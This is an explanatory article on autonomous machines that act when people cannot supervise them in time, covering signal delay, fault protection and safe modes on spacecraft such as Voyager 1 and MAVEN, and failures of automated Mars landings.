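# Autonomous systems that humans cannot supervise in real time

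## When human supervision is impossible, too slow or only costly

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. People still supervise many of these systems. For example, a supervisor can watch a warehouse robot and stop it. Others, such as spacecraft far from Earth, vehicles under polar ice, and the devices that protect power lines from short circuits, have to act before any person could see the situation and respond. Engineers have built and trusted such machines for decades. They are now relevant to the newer question of whether *general-purpose agents*, which can pursue many kinds of goals in unfamiliar situations and form plans their designers did not foresee, should also act unsupervised. The answer depends a good deal on why supervision is missing. Sometimes no signal could arrive in time, sometimes people react too slowly,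 and sometimes supervision is possible but costs money.

### The test

*Live supervision* means that a person can see what a system is doing and change it before the outcome becomes final. The *decision deadline* is the time within which an action must happen to make a difference. *Supervision time* is the time a person's correction needs to take effect, and it has three parts: the signal's travel out and back, the wait for a contact, and the time a person needs to understand and decide. Live supervision exists only if supervision time is shorter than the deadline:

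2d/v + w + h < D

Here d is the distance, v the speed of the signal, w the wait for a contact, h the human's time and D the deadline.

Spending more cannot reduce the round-trip signal time 2d/v over a distance d below a minimum, because the signal speed v is limited. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so the reply to a question sent to a spacecraft one light-day away (about 26 billion kilometres, roughly the distance of Voyager 1) arrives after two days. Sea water absorbs most radio signals, so underwater communication usually relies on sound, which travels at only about 1.5 kilometres per second.

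The wait w depends on equipment and geometry. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020), written mainly by engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, attributes it to weak signals that carry little data, orbits and nights that interrupt the link, and the large maps that planners on Earth need to choose a route. A lander on Mercury would work through six weeks of night without ground contact. Paying for a relay satellite can often shorten such a wait by adding contacts.

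The human delay, h, also has a minimum. A person needs about a fifth of a second to press a button when a lamp lights, and far longer to understand an unfamiliar fault.

Supervision is *impossible* when the signal's travel time alone exceeds the deadline, or when no signal can get through. For example, if a valve sticks open on a spacecraft one light-day away and the fuel will run out in ten hours, no amount of spending can get a correction there from Earth in time.

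Supervision is *too slow* when a link exists but people cannot react before the deadline. A protective relay, which detects short circuits on a high-voltage line and signals a breaker to open, may have about a fiftieth of a second to recognise a fault. An operator in the same building needs ten times as long just to press a button, so a faster link would not help.

Supervision is *costly* when a person could intervene in time, but doing so would take extra money or staff or slow the work down. If a program drafts a contract due tomorrow, there are twenty-four hours for a review that takes twenty minutes, so an owner who skips it does so by choice. Some space missions are also in this category. Intrepid, a proposed lunar rover, would have to cover 1,800 kilometres in four years, and Amini and colleagues write that on this schedule people could step in no more than once every 6 to 16 kilometres,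 or about 110 to 300 times in the whole mission. Radio signals reach the Moon in little more than a second, so the schedule limits supervision, not the signal delay.

### What waiting changes

The deadline for human help depends partly on the system's design. A *safe state* is a condition that a system can enter unaided and hold until people can act. Most spacecraft carry *fault protection*, onboard software that detects faults and starts a preset response. Often that response is to enter a safe state, in which the craft stops its scientific work, keeps itself warm and powered, and listens for instructions. This extends the deadline from minutes to weeks, so people can again respond in time. Supervision is then costly rather than impossible, because the mission loses time for scientific work while people decide what to do.

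Waiting for human decisions can cause long delays. The Dawn probe to the asteroid belt had an electric engine that needed to thrust almost continuously to stay on course. Losing four days of thrust delayed its first planned orbit around the dwarf planet Ceres by 26 days, and losing seven could have delayed it by about 50, according to Amini and colleagues. Dawn still reached Ceres, with engineers on Earth making the decisions in the meantime.

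A system cannot always pause and wait for instructions. A spacecraft that suspends its work during a flyby of Jupiter's moon Europa may lose the measurements it was sent to make, because the flyby continues while operators on Earth read the fault log. In 2005 the Deep Impact mission steered a small craft into a comet about 7 kilometres across at 10 kilometres per second. Nobody on the ground could determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit beforehand, so the craft had to correct its own aim. A single spacecraft can therefore need almost no autonomy in cruise and a great deal an hour before an encounter. Whether supervision is impossible, too slow or only costly depends more on the decision than on the machine.

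Relying on a safe state also requires some autonomy, because the machine has to recognise a problem and stop without human approval, but stopping is the only action it takes on its own.

### From "move and wait" to levels of automation

Researchers studied this trade of time for control in the laboratory before it arose in deep space. In the early 1960s some engineers suspected that a signal delay would make it impossible to operate a mechanical arm from far away. Ferrell (1964) tested this with a simple gripper in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the journal article of the same title, Ferrell (1965) reported that most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without being told to. They made a movement without seeing its result, stopped until the delayed picture caught up, and then made the next. This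 took longer, but they completed the work.

A formula in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* shows how much longer. For a task of N movements, the completion time is

t = t_r + Σ(t_m + t_w) + (t_r + t_d)N + t_g + t_d

where t_r is the person's reaction time, t_m and t_w are the duration of each movement and the pause after it, t_g is the time to grasp the object, and t_d is the delay. The delay enters N + 1 times. In a task of ten movements, then, every extra second of delay adds eleven seconds.

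Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, extended the result to an arm with the full range of human arm and hand movement. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg in 360 trials, half of them viewed through a television picture delayed by 3.5 seconds. Every subject adopted move and wait without instruction, and the delayed tasks took about ten times as long. Precise positioning suffered most. Operators also had trouble holding still while they waited, because breathing alone made their hands drift. In a 2025 experiment on remote surgery, *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability via brain activity*, many operators adopted the same strategy at delays of only 200 to 300 milliseconds.

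Move and wait works with blocks and pegs because they stay where they are, and the arm can safely hold still without anything in the scene getting worse. The same operators would have failed with a falling object or a moving target, however patient they were.

The MIT group responded by letting the remote machine make small decisions itself. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, simulated a gripper that could perform three short routines on its own: grasp and lift a block, search for the hole, and lower the block and let go. The operator chose when to start a routine and could switch it off. The routines reduced the strain on the operator's perception more than they shortened the task, and they took more training than direct control. Operators also tended to want pictures while a routine ran, to stay confident it was doing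 what they had intended.

Ferrell and Sheridan's *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (1967) developed the general scheme, in which a remote unit makes limited decisions under a distant supervisor. Sheridan later noted in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that this helped even without a transmission delay, when a gripper had to react faster than its operator could to avoid a collision or dropping an object.

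The best-known product of this line of work is a ten-level scale of automation from research on underwater vehicles. It appears in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people control these vehicles, along with their arms and sensors, at different degrees of automation. At the time, according to Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, submersibles without a cable could only follow simple courses, either pre-programmed or homing on a target. Later writers usually reproduce the scale in condensed form. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 it acts without involving the human at all.

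Time appears only at level 6 of that scale, with no duration specified. A ten-second window for a veto allows real supervision if the operator sees a live picture and understands it at once, but not if the picture takes twelve seconds to arrive. The scale describes how designers have divided decisions between human and machine, but not whether the human can exercise their share in time.

Amini and colleagues compare the time communication takes with the time in which events unfold. They argue that when communication takes longer, plans made in advance cannot guarantee safe control and the craft needs autonomous functions. They add that a long delay matters less when nothing unexpected happens during it. Early missions could rely on timed lists of commands regardless of delay because engineers could predict what the craft would encounter.

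### A score that leaves out the deadline

A 2026 proposal tries to turn the idea into a single number. de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, define an Autonomy Necessity Score for seven mission designs, from satellites near Earth to buoys on a sea of Saturn's moon Titan:

ANS(τ) = min(1, log₁₀(τ + 1)/5)

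where τ is the round-trip delay in seconds. For a landing on Mars they take τ = 840, or 14 minutes. The logarithm of 841 is 2.925, and a fifth of that is 0.585. For satellites close to Earth they take τ = 1. The logarithm of 2 is 0.301, which gives 0.060. The score reaches its ceiling of 1 at a delay of about 28 hours.

The accompanying text describes the score as derived from the ratio of the delay to the time scale of critical events, but the printed formula contains only the delay. The paper's own missions show that this omission is serious. The Mars landing and a set of navigation satellites orbiting Mars both score 0.585, although the landing is over in seven minutes and a satellite in a stable orbit can often wait for a reply. One of the near-Earth systems must pass a target from satellite to satellite in under half a second, but its round-trip delay is one second. The delay is at least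 twice the deadline, much as in the Mars landing, yet the system scores only 0.060. De Curtò and colleagues conclude that a mission with that score can in principle send every decision through the ground.

The gap is even clearer with a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Messages cross the Earth and return in a fraction of a second, so a defence against the worm would score near zero whether the worm took a month to spread or a minute. The formula measures remoteness, which is one cause of missing supervision, and leaves out every case in which people are too slow.

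One of the inputs is also doubtful. For a group of five underwater minesweeping vehicles, de Curtò and colleagues use a worst-case round trip of 0.1 seconds, which gives a score of 0.008. Sound travels through water at about 1.5 kilometres per second, so a signal could reach only 75 metres and return in that time. Elsewhere in the paper, the same vehicles communicate by sound over 3 kilometres. At that distance the round trip takes 4 seconds and the score is 0.14, about seventeen times higher.

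The paper also contains a sounder measure, a chart that plots each system's delay against the time scale of its critical events. Amini and colleagues make the same comparison, which requires no logarithm.

### How much alone, and how broad

How much a system does without live supervision is separate from how many kinds of task it can take on, though discussions of autonomy often confuse the two. A protective relay may act for years without anyone approving a decision, but it can only open a breaker. Acting without live supervision on a fixed kind of task, with a fixed set of actions, is called *domain-bounded autonomy*. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject, but only when a user prompts it, can take on many kinds of task but has little autonomy.

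*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes a similar distinction for software. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as a choice separate from the agent's abilities. It gives the examples of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, unwatched, and an agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy, even though it can do less.

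Designers can also constrain a broadly trained system by limiting the actions it can choose. De Curtò and colleagues gave three general language models ten spacecraft faults and had them choose a response to each from a closed list. The best model chose correctly in 80 percent of cases. The experiment is little help in judging when a spacecraft should simply wait, because always choosing the most cautious option was wrong in all ten scenarios.

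This matters for arguments from precedent, because a long delay is a reason for a system to act alone but not, by itself, a reason for it to have a wide range of goals and actions. Justifying that range would also require the premise that the situations the system will meet are too varied for a fixed set of responses.

### Supervision before and after the event

People who cannot supervise a system live can still supervise it at other times. Before it acts, they can choose its design, test it, set limits and approve plans. Sheridan proposed simulators in which an operator could try out a manoeuvre on a model before using the real machine. The Mars link that de Curtò and colleagues analyse shows how a decision can be made in advance. When the Sun comes between the two planets, the signal is too weak for the receiver at the normal data rate of 64 kilobits per second, but lowering the rate to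 4 kilobits per second restores the link. Engineers know years ahead when this will happen, so they can set the rule for changing the rate and leave the spacecraft to apply it.

Afterwards, people can read the records, repair the software and change the rules for the next occasion. This works only if the system survives and the damage is reversible. Dawn's engineers could make up for lost thrust by delaying the spacecraft's arrival, but nobody can repeat a failed flyby.

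People can supervise a system in advance only to the extent that they can predict what it will do, which is harder when it has a broader range of behaviour. Amini and colleagues accept Deep Impact's self-steering because engineers could model its decisions well enough to trust them. If a machine recognises twenty faults and has ten responses, a team can check all two hundred pairings before launch. A team cannot list every case for a system that forms its own plans, so the people who approve it must rely on samples of its behaviour and whatever limits they can place around it.

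## Voyager 1: a spacecraft that protects itself and waits for instructions

Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977, flew past Jupiter and Saturn, and since 2012 has travelled through interstellar space, beyond the Sun's bubble of particles and magnetic fields. On November 18, 2026 it reached a distance of one light-day, which means a radio signal takes a day to travel each way. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore cannot stop a fault that causes its damage within two days. The craft's only defense against such faults is its fault protection software, which keeps it stable until people can take over and leaves nearly all diagnosis and repair to them.

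### How fault protection works

Engineers write fault protection as a set of small programs, each for one kind of failure. Each program begins with a *monitor*, a routine that reads a measurement, such as a battery's voltage or a fuel line's temperature, at regular intervals. It compares each reading with a *threshold*, the limit beyond which engineers consider the value dangerous. Tightening the threshold leaves more time to respond but causes more needless alarms.

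A single reading beyond the threshold may be false, because radiation or electrical noise can corrupt it. The software therefore makes a *persistence check*, responding only after several bad readings in a row. Suppose a sensor reports once a second and one reading in a thousand is false. Without the check, there would be about 86 false alarms a day. If the software waits for three bad readings in a row, the probability of a false alarm in any given second falls to (1/1000)³, or one in a billion, which is about one false alarm every 32 years. The response starts only two seconds later. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a sensor stuck at a false value will pass the check every time, so designers often compare it with a second sensor.

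If the fault persists, the software starts a response that engineers chose in advance. It may switch from a suspect unit to its backup, turn off nonessential equipment, or restart a computer. Many spacecraft try mild measures first and harsher ones if the fault remains. The last resort is usually *safe mode*, the spacecraft's form of a safe state, in which it takes up a stable position and waits for instructions from the ground.

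A spacecraft's safe position depends on where it is. The Galileo probe, which orbited Jupiter from 1995 to 2003, went into safe mode several times because of the planet's radiation. Amini and colleagues credit a feature called "smart safing" with holding the probe at an angle that kept its instruments at a safe temperature, even though operators lost control immediately.

A spacecraft's software cannot easily tell a broken radio receiver from a period when Earth sends no commands. Spacecraft therefore carry a *command-loss timer*, a countdown that restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If it reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a fault in the craft's own equipment and tries other receivers, antennas or orientations in a set order. If engineers choose a short countdown, it may expire merely because the ground team was busy, but a longer one delays the response to a real fault.

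In April 1978, the timer on Voyager 2, the twin of Voyager 1, first disrupted contact with Earth and then helped restore it. After a week without a command, the timer ran out and the software switched to the backup receiver, which had a fault and could no longer follow changes in the frequency of the signal from Earth. The software later switched back to the primary receiver, which soon failed permanently. Engineers had to wait another week for the timer to switch to the backup again. They learned to adjust the frequency of their transmissions to suit the damaged receiver, and Voyager 2 continued to use it on its way to Uranus and Neptune.

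### Two faults in autumn 2026

According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026), Voyager 1's first loss of contact that autumn ended before the team had sent any command to investigate. The antennas of the Deep Space Network, NASA's system for communicating with distant spacecraft, found no signal on October 18 or at the next scheduled attempt on October 19, but the signal was back on October 20.

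Engineers found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that their backups had turned on. Fault protection automatically switches to the backups if the onboard computers detect a problem with the active thrusters. The thrusters keep the antenna aimed at Earth, so a temporary loss of aim would explain the silence. On October 29, however, NASA JPL was still investigating the cause of the silence, and engineers did not yet know why the thrusters had gone offline. Kareem Badaruddin, the mission manager, said the team had never seen the spacecraft do anything like it.

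The automatic switch put Voyager 1 back in contact as early as any command from Earth could have, and engineers did not need to know what was wrong. If they had sent a perfect correction as soon as they missed the signal on October 18, it would have reached the craft on October 19, and they would have seen the result on October 20.

Fault protection did not clear the next fault. On November 14 the network's station in Canberra received Voyager 1's carrier, the plain radio wave on which data normally travels, with no data on it. NASA announced the problem four days later in *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). According to Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026), the transmitter and the computer that controls the craft's orientation must both be working, because the carrier could not reach Earth unless the antenna was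 pointing the right way. Engineers also used the carrier, together with calculations of the trajectory, to confirm the light-day crossing, as YubaNet's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Makes History Reaching One Light-Day from Earth* (2026) explains.

The cause of the missing data is unknown. Foust (2026) reports in *Light-day journey* that the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, compared the problem to a 2023 fault that engineers traced to an onboard computer. The comparison is reasonable, but the 2023 fault produced a repeating pattern of ones and zeroes, whereas the carrier signal received in November 2026 had no data encoded on it. Engineers were also checking for a connection with the October loss of contact but had not found one by November 18. Foust also describes an ageing part inside a fuel tank that is breaking up and could eventually block the thrusters, but nobody has publicly linked it to either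 event.

Each test takes two days. Dodd told reporters that "we can't do anything fast". NASA said on November 27 that its team was still working to diagnose the problem, and there was no newer update when Tangermann (2026) reviewed the case on December 2 in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*. The spacecraft was still transmitting its carrier signal, but no data had returned.

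### What people had to repair

Voyager 1's fixed responses could not resolve the 2023 fault. On November 14, the flight data subsystem, the computer that packages the spacecraft's measurements for transmission, began repeating the same pattern. KSL's *Voyager 1 stops communicating with Earth* reported that commands to restart it did not restore usable data. The spacecraft still received and carried out commands, according to NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer*, so engineers could run experiments on it.

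The most useful experiment was a "poke", a command sent in early March 2024 to make the computer try different parts of its software, in case it could get around a damaged section. At the time, a signal took 22.5 hours in each direction. The result arrived on March 3, engineers began to decode it on March 7, and three days later they recognised it as a copy of the computer's memory, according to *NASA finds clue while solving Voyager 1's communication breakdown case*. They used the copy to confirm that a small part of the memory was corrupt, as NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* reported. One failed chip had damaged about 3 percent of the memory. The team moved the affected code elsewhere in the memory and received readable data again on April 20, according to Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar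 space* (2026). Normal scientific work had resumed by June.

The 158 days between the fault and the first readable data were long enough for about 84 round trips of 45 hours, but the team needed only a few. People spent most of the delay understanding a computer designed in the 1970s, so a shorter distance would not have saved much time. The delay did little harm because nothing on the craft was getting worse, but the mission lost months of measurements from a region that only the two Voyagers have explored.

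Fault protection can also create work for people. On October 16, 2024, engineers told Voyager 1 to turn on a heater. The spacecraft should have had ample power for it, but the command triggered fault protection. Two days later the Deep Space Network could not find the signal. According to NASA, the team correctly guessed that the software had lowered the main transmitter's data rate, which saves power but changes the signal the antennas must look for. The team found the signal the same day. On October 19 communication seemed to stop altogether, according to MeriTalk's *Is Voyager 1's Journey Coming to an End*. The software had turned off the main transmitter, according to The Debrief's *Voyager 1 is back online again*. Engineers turned it back on in November, and data collection resumed in the week of November 18.

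This response was probably unnecessary, and it interrupted the science for a month. However, the team knew the few things the software could do, so they could infer a likely cause from the silence and knew where to look. A system with more freedom might have found a better response to a heater, but people a light-day away would have had much more trouble working out what it had done.

Voyager 2 lost contact in July 2023 because a routine series of commands from its operators turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. At a distance of almost 20 billion kilometres, the craft could no longer receive instructions or return data. Engineers had already programmed it to correct its orientation several times a year, so they could have waited 86 days for the next correction, on October 15. Instead they used the most powerful transmitter at the Canberra station to send a command to turn the antenna,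 hoping that enough of the signal would reach the craft despite the antenna's poor aim. Data began to arrive on August 4, after the 37 hours a signal takes to go out and back. The attempt restored contact ten weeks early, and the team could risk it because the scheduled correction would follow if it failed.

### When stopping is the wrong response

Voyager 1 can wait months for instructions because it has no manoeuvre to make and nothing to run into. The Dawn probe could not wait as long without consequence, because each day of lost thrust delayed its arrival in orbit around Ceres by about a week. In September 2014, shortly before arrival, a particle of radiation disabled part of its electric engine and the craft went into safe mode. Dawn's weak engine had to match the speed of Ceres gradually, and during the pause the craft drifted off its planned path, so engineers had to design a new,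 slower approach.

New Horizons could not postpone its flyby of Pluto. On July 4, 2015, ten days before the flyby, its main computer overloaded while compressing pictures and storing the flyby commands at the same time. Fault protection switched to the backup computer and put the craft in safe mode. Contact returned after about an hour and a half. The team took until July 7 to rebuild the files and settings for the flyby, with nine hours between each command and its reply. The mission lost a small part of its planned observations, none of them from the closest approach.

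The same fault on July 13 would have ruined the flyby, because the craft would have passed Pluto before engineers could restore it. The team had therefore set the software to respond differently in the days around the encounter. It would try to clear a fault and rejoin the timed sequence of observations instead of waiting for Earth. When the Juno probe went into safe mode 13 hours before a close pass of Jupiter in October 2016, it lost that pass's measurements, but its orbit brought it back for another pass 53 days later.

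Entering orbit around a planet is harder still, because the craft will fly past unless its engine slows it during one short period. The Cassini probe's engine had to burn for 96 minutes to enter orbit around Saturn in 2004. A signal then took 84 minutes to reach Earth. If the engine had stopped in the first minute, controllers would have learned of it 84 minutes later, and their command would have reached Cassini more than an hour after the burn should have ended. Supervising the burn from Earth was therefore strictly impossible. Cassini's software could instead switch to a second main engine and complete the burn.

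Designers prepare for such a phase by changing what counts as a good reason to stop. Let F be the cost of stopping when nothing is wrong, M the extra cost of carrying on through a real fault, and p the probability that the fault is real. Stopping makes sense when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that during cruise a needless stop loses 3 days of work, while ignoring a real fault would lose the remaining 3,000 days of the mission. Then the software should stop if the probability of a fault is above about 0.1 percent. During orbit insertion, stopping loses the orbit whether or not the fault is real. A needless stop now loses perhaps 3,000 days, while stopping for a real fault saves only the value of an intact craft that has missed its planet. If that value is 300 days, the software should stop only if the probability of a fault is above about 91 percent.

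Engineers turn off monitors whose responses would interrupt the burn. They power up backup units beforehand so that switching to them takes little time, and they design the computer to resume the sequence after a restart. Amini and colleagues trace automatic retries of critical sequences to the Mariner 6 and 7 missions of 1969 and the Viking missions to Mars.

The Japanese probe Akatsuki shows why the decision to stop or continue a maneuver should account for the value of an intact craft. During its attempt to enter orbit around Venus in December 2010, a blocked valve disturbed the flow of fuel to its engine and the craft began to swing out of position. The software stopped the engine after less than three of the planned twelve minutes, and Akatsuki flew past the planet. The engine was already damaged, so continuing might not have worked either. Stopping saved the rest of the craft, and in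 December 2015 engineers used its small steering thrusters to put it into orbit around Venus.

The drawbacks of waiting are a reason for what Amini and colleagues call restorative fault management, software that would return a craft to a usable condition without waiting for the ground. The craft would be allowed to do more on its own, but only to recover functions that its designers specified. It would not have to choose new goals. New Horizons, for example, would only have had to restart known equipment and resume a known sequence.

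### MAVEN and the limits of safe mode

This approach assumes that safe mode keeps a spacecraft safe. NASA's MAVEN orbiter had studied the atmosphere of Mars for eleven years when it passed behind the planet on December 6, 2025. The network found no signal after it emerged. Williams (2026), in *NASA Bids Farewell to MAVEN Mars Mission in Public Teleconference*, reports that a review board that began meeting in February judged the craft unrecoverable and that NASA announced the end of the mission on June 3, 2026.

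Engineers recovered a fragment of data from recordings of the radio signals. *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy* reported that the data showed MAVEN was in safe mode and spinning at about 2.7 revolutions per minute when it emerged. In Astronomy's *NASA fails to reestablish contact, decommissions MAVEN*, MAVEN's project manager said this indicated a problem the spacecraft "probably couldn't recover from". The spin kept the solar panels from charging the batteries, which ran down over several hours until the radio lost power. MAVEN did not respond to commands to restart the computers.

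NASA attributes the loss of the craft to its drained batteries, but does not consider them the root cause of the failure. The board had found nothing abnormal in the weeks before the failure, and by June nobody had established why MAVEN began to spin. NASA expected the board's final report later in 2026.

Controllers could not rescue MAVEN because they had no working link to it, and they learned about the spin only by analysing recordings afterwards. With a link, they might have had time to respond, since a signal to Mars and back takes at most about 45 minutes and the batteries lasted for hours. Safe mode gives people time only if the craft can hold steady and recharge its batteries, and MAVEN could do neither.

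## Landing on Mars without a pilot

A spacecraft landing on Mars has no safe state to enter. Once it meets the atmosphere, it will reach the ground within minutes, so its software must finish the landing or lose the craft. This phase, called *entry, descent and landing*, lasted about seven minutes for NASA's rover Perseverance, which landed in Jezero Crater on February 18, 2021.

When Perseverance landed on Mars, its radio signals took 11 minutes and 22 seconds to reach Earth, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021). By the time engineers learned that the rover had entered the atmosphere, it had been on the ground for more than four minutes. An immediate correction would have arrived almost 16 minutes after touchdown. A different landing date would not have helped much. Even when Mars is at its closest, about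 55 million kilometres away, a round trip takes about six minutes, so a reply to the entry signal would arrive with a minute of the descent left.

### What Perseverance could decide

Perseverance landed itself using pre-programmed commands and control software, Spaceflight Now reported. Engineers had fixed the order of events, and the software could make only limited choices within most of them.

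The capsule entered the atmosphere at about 20,000 kilometres per hour. Its centre of mass lay slightly to one side, so it flew at a tilt and generated some lift. The computer could fire small thrusters to roll the capsule and point that lift up, down or sideways. The computer chose the roll angle from its estimate of the distance to the target. Engineers had chosen the target and written the rules for converting an error in distance into a roll angle.

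The capsule then opened its parachute. Earlier Mars landers did this when they had slowed to a set speed. Perseverance used a new "range trigger" (AVweb, *NASA Shows Dramatic Footage Of Perseverance Landing*). Its computer would open the parachute early if the capsule was going to overshoot the target and late if it was going to fall short. The computer could choose only when to open it, within speed limits that engineers had set to protect the parachute.

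As Perseverance descended, its computer's estimate of its position could be wrong by a kilometre or more, because the computer calculated position by adding up measured accelerations, and small errors accumulated. *Terrain-relative navigation* corrected the estimate. After the heat shield fell away, a camera photographed the ground, and the computer looked for the same features in a stored map made from pictures taken in orbit. The shift between picture and map gave the rover's true position. The system had about 20 seconds to find a safe place to land, according to Fierce Electronics' *How Perseverance landed on Mars with its terrain nav system*. Andrew Johnson of JPL had led the system's development for six years.

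The computer then chose the safest landing spot within reach, up to about 600 metres to the side, using a second stored map on which engineers had rated the ground for slopes, rocks and sand. It could not detect hazards itself, so a boulder missing from the map would still have been a danger. The mission's engineers estimated that this navigation raised the chance of a safe landing in Jezero from 80 or 85 percent to about 99 percent.

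At about 2,100 metres the rover and its descent stage, a frame with rocket engines, dropped away from the parachute, according to NASA. The software continuously adjusted the engines to follow a path to the chosen spot, slowing the craft to 2.7 kilometres per hour. About 12 seconds before touchdown, the descent stage began lowering the rover on cables. The computer detected touchdown when the thrust needed to hold everything up fell and stayed low, because the ground was carrying the rover. It then cut the cables, and the descent stage flew off and crashed some distance away.

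### Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown

NASA's Mars Polar Lander had a much simpler way to recognise the ground, and that method probably caused the loss of the craft on December 3, 1999. To save money, the project did not equip the lander to send measurements to Earth during the descent, so investigators had no flight data. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the review board still had "little doubt" about the probable cause. A different cause is possible in principle, and SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists six possible causes, including a landing site too rough to survive.

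Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The computer read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, and if two readings in a row showed contact, it recorded a touchdown.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The jolt could set off a touchdown sensor for 5 to 33 milliseconds. Engineers knew this, and the system requirements forbade using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, at a height they later set at 40 metres. But the computer had to start reading the sensors long before that, to keep the load on its processor constant. The software specification left out the rule against early use, and the programmers did not write a step to erase a touchdown signal stored too early.

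At 40 metres the software checked for faulty sensors, rejecting any that showed contact at that moment. The jolt had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed. But the software still had the touchdown signal stored, so it shut down the engines. The lander, already falling at 13 metres per second, would have hit the ground at about 22.

A jolt of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings. A shorter one may also cover two, depending on when it starts. A 16-millisecond jolt does so about six times in ten. After the loss, engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. The longest jolts in the two tests lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds, so JPL concluded that both would have led to the engines shutting off.

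One line of code fixed the problem on the next lander by clearing any stored touchdown signal until the lander had descended to 40 metres. Requiring more readings in a row, the usual persistence check, would have worked poorly. A 33-millisecond jolt can cover four readings, so the software would have needed five, and five readings can take the full 50 milliseconds allowed for stopping the engines.

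People had several chances to find the error before the landing. They tested the software with a sensor stuck in the "contact" position, and it correctly ignored that sensor, but they never tried a brief false signal. In June 1998 they unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but a wiring mistake kept the signals from reaching it. They fixed the wiring but did not repeat the test. Shortly before arrival, a team of more than 50 senior experts named a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, then accepted the contractor's assurance about the design. The error was finally exposed in a test of the next lander, when an engineer pressed a touchdown button too early and let go, and the simulated engines stopped at the wrong time.

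### Schiaparelli's altitude below ground

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to rehearse a Mars landing, and it crashed on October 19, 2016. It transmitted data on the way down, so investigators could reconstruct the descent almost second by second. In *ExoMars 2016*, the inquiry's chairman, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), traced the crash to a sensor that measured rotation.

When the parachute filled, the capsule swung faster than the sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a flag to show that it had reached its limit. For the roughly one second that the flag lasted, the software assumed that the capsule was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, although it was actually swinging back and forth. By the end of that second, the computer's estimate of the capsule's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, so it calculated that the capsule was nearly upside down.

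This error did no harm until the radar came on almost a minute later. The radar measured the distance r to the ground along the capsule's axis, and the software converted it to a height using the angle θ between that axis and the vertical:

h = r cos θ

The capsule was hanging almost straight down, so the true value of θ was close to zero. The incorrect value of 165 degrees turned a distance of 3.7 kilometres into a height of minus 3.6 kilometres.

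The software found that the radar readings disagreed with the estimate from its motion sensors. The designers had foreseen such a disagreement but assumed that a faulty radar would be the cause. They had also reasoned that the capsule could not land without the radar, so after five seconds of disagreement the software used the radar readings anyway. Combined with the false orientation, these gave a negative height, which was below the threshold for releasing the parachute, so the software released it.

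The engines were supposed to stop when the capsule's combined energy from speed and height was low. The estimated height of minus 3.6 kilometres contributed about −13,000 joules per kilogram, while even a speed of 100 metres per second would have added only 5,000. The engines therefore stopped after 3 seconds instead of 30, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* describes. Schiaparelli fell for 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

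The designers had believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds, and nobody measured its duration when the sensor arrived. With a flag that short, the orientation error would have been about 2.5 degrees, and the inquiry thought Schiaparelli would probably have landed. The project's simulations had produced swings faster than 150 degrees per second, but engineers did not investigate what would happen at the sensor's limit.

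According to the inquiry, Schiaparelli's software performed as expected. Mars Polar Lander's computer also ran its code as written, if the board was right about the cause. Neither failure required a broken component. Each computer applied its rules to an event that the designers had left out, and nobody could intervene when the result was absurd.

### Why lunar landers also descend alone

A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. Soviet operators on Earth drove two Lunokhod rovers there in the 1970s, but a rover can stop while its driver waits for the next picture. A lander can wait only by hovering, which uses fuel. If its engine failed, it would speed up by almost 6 metres per second during the signal's round trip and the one second a person needs to react, enough to wreck most landers. People on Earth are therefore too slow to supervise the final descent, though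 they could supervise a decision with a deadline of a minute.

People can still help before the descent begins. In February 2024, while Intuitive Machines' first lander, IM-1, was orbiting the Moon, its team discovered that its laser rangefinders would not work. They kept it in orbit for another two hours while they changed its software from Earth to use a different instrument. The lander still tipped over when it landed.

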